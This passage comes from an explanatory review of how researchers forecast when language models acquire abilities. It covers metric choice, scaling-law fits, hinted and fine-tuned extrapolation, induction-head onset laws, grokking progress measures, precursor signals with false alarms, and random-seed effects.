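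Dependencies between skills may matter even more. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts of why networks learn skills in the order they do. In these accounts, the order depends on how often each skill appears in the data, on one skill triggering the next once it is learned, or on broad training supplying what a narrow skill needs. Language models saved at intervals during training can do component tasks before they can do the tasks that combine them. If addition requires carrying digits and carrying is rare in the training text, a model will learn addition late however often sums appear, and a forecast based on the frequency of sums will be too early.

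Finally, the formulas contain constants that nobody can yet derive. Nam and colleagues found by training their small network that it needed 800 examples of a skill. A large Transformer that learns from varied text may need far more or far fewer, and the number may change as the network grows, since larger networks generally learn more from each example. Errors in a formula's inputs also cause errors in its forecast. In the formula D = m/p_k, if someone overestimates a skill's frequency by a factor of ten, the network will need ten times as much text as predicted to learn the skill.

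## Sudden benchmark gains and forecasts from smaller models

Developers can test small models and extend the trend to larger ones even when they can't list a model's skills or count how often the training text calls for each one. Most forecasts of AI abilities work this way. But an emergent ability, as Wei and colleagues define it, has no visible trend to extend until it appears, so much of the research since 2022 has looked for better ways to measure small models.

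### How steady progress can look like a jump

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Suppose a problem's answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
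|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting wrong tokens would show progress at every step, but a tester who counted only fully correct answers on 100 problems would have about a 90% chance of recording a zero for the weakest model and concluding that it lacked the ability.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many reported jumps arise like this. They supposed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, so that it equals (N/c)^(−a) for some constants a and c. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is

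Accuracy ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^(−a))

For accuracy to stay constant as answers get longer, N has to grow in proportion to L^(1/a). If a were 0.5, an answer ten times as long would need a network 100 times as large.

They tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. By generating many more test problems, they also showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

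For other models, the researchers had to rely mostly on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks. More than 92% of the reported cases of emergence came from two ways of scoring: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option. When the researchers rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

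The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on how many BIG-Bench results use those two scores. The arithmetic experiment is more convincing because it changed only the scoring and kept the outputs the same.

### Replies to the metric argument

In arithmetic, only the right answer matters, as Jason Wei argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. One wrong digit in the total makes an invoice wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the choice of metric as partly a question of what counts as mastering a task. The steep rise in usable answers is real, even if it results from steady improvement in predicting single tokens.

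The metric argument is more useful as a forecasting method. If accuracy per token follows a trend, a forecaster can extend it and calculate the success rate for whole answers. However, a small error in the per-token forecast becomes a larger error in the whole-answer forecast. Someone who predicts 0.95 per token expects about 60% of ten-token answers to be right, but if the true figure is 0.93, only about 48% will be.

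The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true. With an average accuracy of 0.9 per token, 90% of answers could be right if all the errors fall in the remaining tenth, or none could be right if every answer contains exactly one wrong token. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because we cannot tell from the argument which metrics will show a jump, or when.

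Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on a similar benchmark called C-Eval. The researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score in models saved at intervals during training. All three measures began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Berti and colleagues point to further discontinuities in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

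The metric argument therefore works best for long answers with exact scoring. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so there is no series of token probabilities to multiply together. If the probability of that letter stays flat and then rises, the jump needs another explanation.

### Why success is harder to forecast than loss

Even loss forecasts depend on choices that are easy to get wrong. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares two formulas for predicting how well larger Pythia models would guess the last word of a passage. A plain power law, which lets the loss fall toward zero, missed by 22% on average. Adding a minimum loss to the formula cut the error to 6%, or to 10% for a second set of Pythia models trained on text without duplicates.

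Forecasts from small models also depend on tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate before each run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these choices. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A forecaster who tunes the small models badly may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for an effect of size.

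A forecast of success on a task has all these problems and some of its own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied one of them in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 0.5, the model answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

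The researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation within a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, as benchmarks commonly do, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

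More training computation tends to raise the probability of wrong options along with the right one. A model that learns that a question asks for a planet may make every planet more likely. These changes do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them can overtake the correct one. The Brier score does not solve the problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A better forecast would need a trend for each wrong option on each question, and nobody has shown that such trends can be extrapolated reliably.

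### Forecasts from loss, computation and other benchmarks

The usual remedy is a two-step fit. A forecaster first fits how the loss falls as computation increases, often using the loss on the correct answers alone. The forecaster then fits how accuracy depends on that loss, usually with a straight line or an S-shaped curve, and uses the second formula to convert the planned model's predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. Data for the second step are easy to collect, because developers can save many copies of a model during one training run and test each one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a version that uses the losses on more than 200 collections of text to predict accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

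Errors in the first step carry over into the second. Where accuracy rises steeply, a slightly wrong loss gives a very wrong score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared two-step fits with a formula that goes straight from computation C to accuracy Q:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests the researchers first rescale Q so that random guessing scores zero. If α were 0.3 and a model scored 20%, ten times the computation would give 45% and a hundred times would give 67%. A tenth of the computation would give 4%, and a hundredth would give 0.2%. A gain that looks sudden on an ordinary graph can therefore follow a regular law.

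The researchers forecast models with up to 6.7 times as much training computation as any used in the fit. The direct formula was wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two-step fits by 4.4 to 4.7. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method is useful for predicting how far an existing ability will improve, but cannot predict when a missing one will appear. The same limit applies to OpenAI's well-known success in forecasting GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a forecast of an ability that had already emerged.

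Forecasters who don't have their own series of small models can use models that other people have released. In what Kearns describes as observational scaling laws, researchers take the scores of many models on many benchmarks and reduce them to a few numbers that account for most of the variation. They treat these numbers as estimates of general capabilities and use them instead of model size to predict scores on a new task. The method takes little compute because it requires no new training.

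The main number it extracts is largely a stand-in for model size, and its estimates fit the original benchmarks too closely. Kearns built an alternative that allows for measurement error and lets size influence capabilities without replacing them, and this version more accurately predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. This tested forecasting from one task to another, so it does not establish how far ahead either method can forecast a larger model.

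### Bringing an onset forward

When every small model scores at chance, a forecaster can make the task easier until some of them succeed. Snell and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the models on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a weaker stage of general training, and more examples brought the onset forward further. The researchers described each curve as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

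where L is the model's loss in its main training, B is roughly the chance score, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They fitted how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples. Then they extended that curve down to the handful of examples used in few-shot prompting.

They tried the method on saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted onset was within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could forecast the onset from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar, they could forecast it only from models trained with about half.

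Under the simple scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, an error of 0.1 in loss is large, because reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much computation. A forecast that only just met the researchers' standard could therefore misjudge the computation needed by a larger factor than the one it extrapolates over.

Hints are another way to make a task easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, even for models that scored almost nothing without them. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

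accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the strength of the hint, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve. F is the floor at which weak models remain, B and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and the β's are fitted constants. Because C and H enter as a sum, a given increase in the hint always has the same effect as multiplying training computation by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original task.

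The stronger-model method gave a much longer lead than fine-tuning. On GSM8K, it forecast the score of the largest model in the Delphi series, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when it included models with a tenth of the computation. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. From two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary fit predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition where the largest model scored 12%.

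When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged results over several random seeds at each level of computation, the mean forecast error for Delphi was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only one seed per level. The method also requires worked solutions, so it is hard to apply to problems that nobody has solved.

Both experiments mainly test the timing of abilities that the researchers already knew would appear. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the larger OpenLLaMA models had succeeded. In their main comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. These tests therefore show little about how often either method would predict an ability that never appeared. Snell and colleagues did make one forecast without knowing the outcome, for a hard programming benchmark on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted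 that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

### How often the trends are regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how performance changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a simple transformation turns into a straight line. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped.

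The other 61% may still be predictable. A jump can follow an S-shaped law like the ones Krajewski and colleagues fitted, although it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve. The 39% figure is better read as a reason to check whether a new task has a trend before assuming one.

Performance on the same task can also follow different trends in two experiments. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, one group's models improved regularly, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. The number of options could matter a great deal if wrong options disturb the trend as the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues describes, but Lourie, Hu and Cho did not isolate the cause. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that changing the text used to measure loss could change which of two training collections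 seemed better for a task.

### A model seven months ahead of trend

Forecasters outside AI companies often plot scores against release dates, because they don't know how much computation went into each model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025 (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026).

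Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend line would have reached its score in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead, by about three months, so the trend may have been getting steeper. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also describes a step up in a field where performance was already improving fast.

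The seven-month figure applies to exploiting known flaws. For finding new ones, the best models had nearly mastered every suitable benchmark Epoch AI had. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but more searching could have produced much of the increase, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

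Whether Mythos broke a trend depends on whether capabilities are plotted against time or against another variable, such as model size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it did not, after allowing for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to make models larger. He regards that renewed ability as the real break. If he is right, a forecaster who knew the model's size might have been less surprised than one who knew only its release date. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend over time assume that size, data and training methods will keep changing at their past pace.

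### When a new training method breaks the forecast

Extrapolating from small models lets a forecaster skip the hardest parts of component analysis, because the scores of small models trained on the same text already reflect what that text contains. The forecast is therefore valid only while the text and training procedure stay the same.

Changing the training text can remove an ability altogether. Krajewski and colleagues trained one series of models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and another on the general web collection C4. The C4 models followed regular trends on eight benchmarks but stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so trends from the first series would have badly mispredicted their code and mathematics scores. Forecasting from loss does not solve this problem, because the earlier evidence that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 paper is that models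 with the same loss have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data.

The forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues also stop at the end of the main training run. Later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can change a model's scores without making it larger, and a trend fitted before that stage can't be used to predict the change.

A forecaster who has small models made with the new method can use them to make a new forecast. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. The second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss on the same test text, when it was still worse at predicting that text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted which version would begin to improve at the higher loss, and both forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss.

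Starting again with small models fails if the new method has no effect on them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that never solves a problem never earns the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Trial runs with small models on hard problems could show no benefit, while a larger model that occasionally succeeds could improve a great deal.

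## Abilities that appear abruptly during training

Many abilities appear partway through a training run, sometimes within a few hundred updates. Comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show how each model changed during training, but a developer who saves copies of the network along the way can look inside them for early signs of a new ability. The best-studied case is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers know which attention heads do this, so they have tested several kinds of forecast on it.

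### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

If a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley and the word "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the attention heads that make such guesses, called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B the next time A appears. It does this for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so it isn't just recalling a memorised phrase.

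An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Predicting the word after the second "Mrs" requires finding the word that followed the first, but the model's initial representation of "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. The previous-token head copies information about each word into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also holds a record of "Mrs". The induction head then finds a position whose record matches the current word and raises the probability of the word at that position. This takes two layers, unless a single layer is impractically wide.

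Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. They measured how much a model gained from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a passage from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for large models was only 1 or 2% of the way through training. One-layer models showed neither change. Some predictions got worse, as one would expect from induction heads. In a passage with several mentions of Mrs Dursley, the models became worse at predicting the first mention of Mrs Potter.

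Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could predict the effect of a design change. They let each head use an adjustable mixture of information about a token and the one before it, which performs the previous-token head's function within a single layer. If induction heads caused the jump, one-layer models should now show it too, and deeper models might show it sooner. The experiments confirmed both predictions. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context.

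For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happen at about the same time, and the researchers had as few as 15 saved copies of each model. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from solved examples in the input to a different set of attention heads.

### A law fitted to training runs

The mechanism explains why an ordinary one-layer model won't form induction heads, but not when a deeper model will. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a rule that predicts the timing by varying two training settings. The batch size, B, is the number of passages the model sees per update, and the context length, C, is the number of tokens in each passage. They fitted their rule to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six from the Pythia family.

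To find the onset, they gave each saved copy of a model a random sequence twice in a row. They measured how strongly each head attended to the right place in the first repetition, and took the point in training where this score turned upwards. The number of updates at onset was roughly

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For a batch size B of 16 sequences and a context length C of 1,024 tokens, the natural logarithm of the number of updates U is 13.26 − 0.37 ln 16 − 0.62 ln 1,024, or about 7.94, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. The number of parameters made no significant difference, so a forecaster could estimate when induction heads will begin to form in a large model from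 a small one trained with the same settings.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size and context length, which are included in both the forecast and the observation. A stricter test is to fit the law to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the law accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation.

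Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with three random seeds at each of six settings. The table compares the average onset with what the formula gives.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

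The onset varied by only 2 to 16% (one standard deviation) between runs with the same settings, which is less than the law's largest errors. The law gives the right order of magnitude and usually the right direction of change, but a developer who needed to predict the onset to within 10% would have to do a trial run.

It is also an extrapolation from other runs. The researchers chose a power law and fitted its constants, as people do with scaling laws for loss. Nobody has derived the values 0.37 and 0.62 from how attention heads learn.

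### What theory gives for the same onset

Two groups have instead studied the model components behind these abilities, and they find that longer contexts delay the onset. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified Transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the formation of the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

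*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains where such a delay comes from in sparse attention, which has to settle on a few tokens out of many. In the paper's simplest model, only one of T tokens matters. Attention starts out evenly spread, so that token gets 1/T of the weight and the network learns from it very slowly. As the network gets better at using the token, it gains more from attending to it, and more attention in turn speeds up learning. This feedback, similar to that between the two layers of a deep linear network, makes the loss fall suddenly after a long plateau. The length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of values that represent each token.

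The exponents changed when the researchers trained an ordinary two-layer Transformer on a more realistic version of the task. The length of the plateau grew as T^0.80 · d^1.29, so doubling d made the plateau about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times in the simple model. The optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task all affected the exponents. In a third experiment, where the network had to look up one of many pairs of tokens, doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long.

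Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite. In their law, a longer context brings the onset forward. They think longer passages help induction heads form because each update contains more text and natural text has more repetitions in a longer passage, but also make it harder by giving the head more places to search. The first two effects probably level off as passages get longer, while the third keeps growing. If so, the law holds only up to some length, beyond which longer contexts would delay the onset. The measurements in the table fit this account. Under the law, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates before the onset by about a third, but it cut them by only about a tenth.

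The training text also determines whether induction heads form at all. None formed when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. In 60 models trained on artificial text, whether they formed depended on how often a token reappeared in a passage and how reliably the same token followed it again. When a tenth of the tokens were repeats, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%.

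### Hidden progress and grokking

The law gives the same onset for every run with the same settings. To predict the onset of a particular run more accurately, a forecaster has to examine the model's internals during that run. This idea came from work on much smaller networks, and *Beyond Progress Measures* outlines the history of that work.

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small Transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 7 = 4). The network soon got the training sums right but failed on new ones. Long afterwards, it rather suddenly got the new ones right too, a phenomenon called grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that Barak and colleagues introduced progress measures in the same year. A progress measure is a quantity inside the network that changes smoothly while its answers show no improvement.

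Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network that had grokked modular addition was doing. It treated each number as an angle and added angles by trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Once the researchers understood the network's trigonometric mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the mechanism during the plateau, and finally removed what it had memorised. Its answers improved suddenly at the end of this gradual change in its weights.

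Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could define the measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, notes that this is the usual procedure. Researchers therefore discover the warning sign too late to use it on that run, and to make a forecast they have to apply the measure to a run that has not finished.

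### Forecasting the onset in a single run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the previous-token head as a precursor to forecast the emergence of induction heads. Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers, identical except for their random seed, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text sometimes repeat. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition lowered a network's loss by 2 units, which means the network gave the right token about seven times the probability.

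The onset came between 5,650 and 7,400 updates, depending on the seed. In every run, a previous-token head reached a set strength before the onset, by a median of 975 updates. The ability tended to appear earlier in runs where the head formed earlier. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 updates, because the loss dropped just as the ability arrived. Rank correlation is therefore not enough to judge a forecast, since a detector that goes off at the moment of the event would get a perfect score. The networks' slight early improvement at copying did not predict when the ability would arrive (a correlation of −0.03).

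Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-update interval, which contained the onset in each of the other 15. Without the precursor, a forecaster could have given only the range for all seeds, which is nearly six times as wide. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It was right for all ten seeds with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and for nine out of ten with a new language.

The fixed lead of 975 updates failed when learning slowed down. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between precursor and onset about 2.3 times as long. What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. Across 80 runs, the early sign came at about 84% of the time to onset, which gives the rule

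onset ≈ 1.19 × time of the early sign

If the sign appears at update 5,000, for example, the forecast is about update 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe found the 84% proportion by looking back over completed runs, then tested the interval on five runs with a new learning rate. It was right for all five. The reason for the proportion is unknown.

### False alarms

A signal that appears in every run will also appear before every onset, so a precursor needs to be tested on runs in which the ability never appears. Howe deliberately created such runs by blocking the ability. In ten of them, the language contained no repetitions, so the networks had nothing from which to learn induction. In five others, the network had only one layer.

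Previous-token heads did not form in the runs without repetition, although Howe had expected them to form and cause false alarms. In that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token doesn't help.

Howe then designed a language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, which gives previous-token heads another use. With repetition again removed, these heads formed in all ten blocked runs, between updates 650 and 4,400, and each was a false alarm. The precursor had been reliable in the first language only because it had no other use there.

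The remedy was to require both a previous-token head and a small improvement at copying at the same test. The improvement at copying alone gave brief false alarms in two runs out of ten, while the combined signal gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the language did contain repetitions, the combined signal ranked the onsets perfectly and preceded them by a median of 1,900 updates. Howe reports no false alarms from suitably chosen signals in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments. That is a good result, but a signal with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 33 runs.

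Previous-token heads also formed before the ability to copy in the public models Pythia and two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. One OLMo-2 model had the head after 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy. The next saved version that Howe tested came after 21 billion tokens, so the gap between the two developments could have been almost any length up to 20 billion tokens.

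All of these forecasts concern one ability, and the timed ones come from two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The forecasts also depend on knowing the mechanism. Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and that a company training a frontier model has one run and no blocked runs to compare it with. A company could create blocked runs on a smaller scale by removing the training text that teaches the ability, but for addition or deception, someone would first have to work out which text that is.

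### A general sign that comes too early

A precursor that worked for any ability would let researchers predict abilities without understanding the mechanism behind each one. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested five candidates on small Transformers that learned eight tasks, including sorting, addition and multiplication. The most reliable was a measure of how many independent dimensions a network's internal states use when it works on a task. This number dropped sharply early in training and then recovered. For the harder tasks, the drop always came before the network could do them.

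This result is weaker than it sounds, because the drop occurred within the first 200 to 1,000 updates for every task and so was bound to precede any ability that took several thousand. Billa found that the depth of the drop separated easy tasks from hard ones but did not predict the order in which the network learned the hard ones. The drop also doesn't indicate when an ability will appear.

Billa also studied a logical puzzle that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model solved half the time by the end of training. The drop came at update 32, many thousands of updates before the model began to succeed. The 410-million-parameter version had a similar drop at the same point, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so its drop would be a false alarm by Howe's standard.

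### When the random seed decides

The onsets in Howe's 30 runs differed by at most 31%. Other abilities vary far more in when they appear, and in some runs they never do. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one test, the model received a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and it passed if it ranked the missing token as the most likely to come next.

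Models of the same size learned this at widely different points in training. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In any one run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because probability is continuous, the jump did not come from marking answers as right or wrong.

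To find what had changed between the two copies, the researchers ran the earlier copy on the same text, replacing only one head's attention pattern with the later copy's. They did this for each head in turn and picked out the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most. Patching in all 16 patterns together gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's ability. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in Olsson and colleagues' account.

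The earlier network could therefore already do most of the remaining work, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The experiment is less informative about how few heads are needed, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same text they used for testing. It also did not forecast the ability, because the patterns came from a network that had already acquired it.

Experiments with artificial tasks support the same explanation. In one, a network had to work out the next state of a cellular automaton, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. The relative positions of those three cells were always the same, but they were harder to find in longer rows. With rows of 512 cells, networks made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the networks began to learn after about 100 updates,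 whatever the row length. Networks with more attention heads also learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so having more heads raises the chance that one finds the pattern. That would explain why learning depends partly on luck and why larger models have an advantage.

### Two peaks instead of one average

Training ten models of each size is enough to show that luck matters, but too few to measure the odds precisely. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly could not, with few in between.

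Such a distribution can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a successful network scores 90% and a failed one 5%. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 at one size to 0.6 at the next, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common result goes from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one network at each size is likely to see a jump, and where it appears depends partly on the seed. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks. On a similar counting task, they could produce either a smooth curve or a sharp jump from the same experiment by choosing different seeds.

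The one real threshold was in the number of layers. Single-layer networks of any width failed on the longer numbers. At three layers, some networks abruptly began to succeed, though most of that size still failed. Beyond three layers, the chance of success grew gradually. A forecaster who looked only at typical results would have overestimated the minimum size needed for the ability.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure based on loss. This limits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about the choice of metric, because a smoother metric does not merge groups of networks that have learned different things.

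Evidence from larger models is less direct. To avoid training many of them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, reset its last attention layer and output weights to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, most models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them reached at least roughly the level of guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level at 10%. The models in the low group had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment mostly tests whether a model relearns to reply with a valid option and is not evidence that acquiring the knowledge itself depends on luck.

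A larger network does not always make the outcome more certain. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. With three layers, most networks applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

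### Why induction heads are more regular

These results seem to conflict with the stable onsets in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments because the two groups measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a general change in attention across random sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the model predicted one correct token in one text. They found that the jump came at different times for different texts testing the same ability, even within a single training run. Averaging over many texts hides much of this variation.

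How often a skill helps with the training text probably matters too. Almost every long passage contains repetitions, so a network gets useful feedback on induction at nearly every update. Baherwani and colleagues also included a simple test of induction, and even their small models passed it early in training. A skill that helps with only a few sentences in a million produces a much weaker training signal, so the starting weights have more influence on the outcome.

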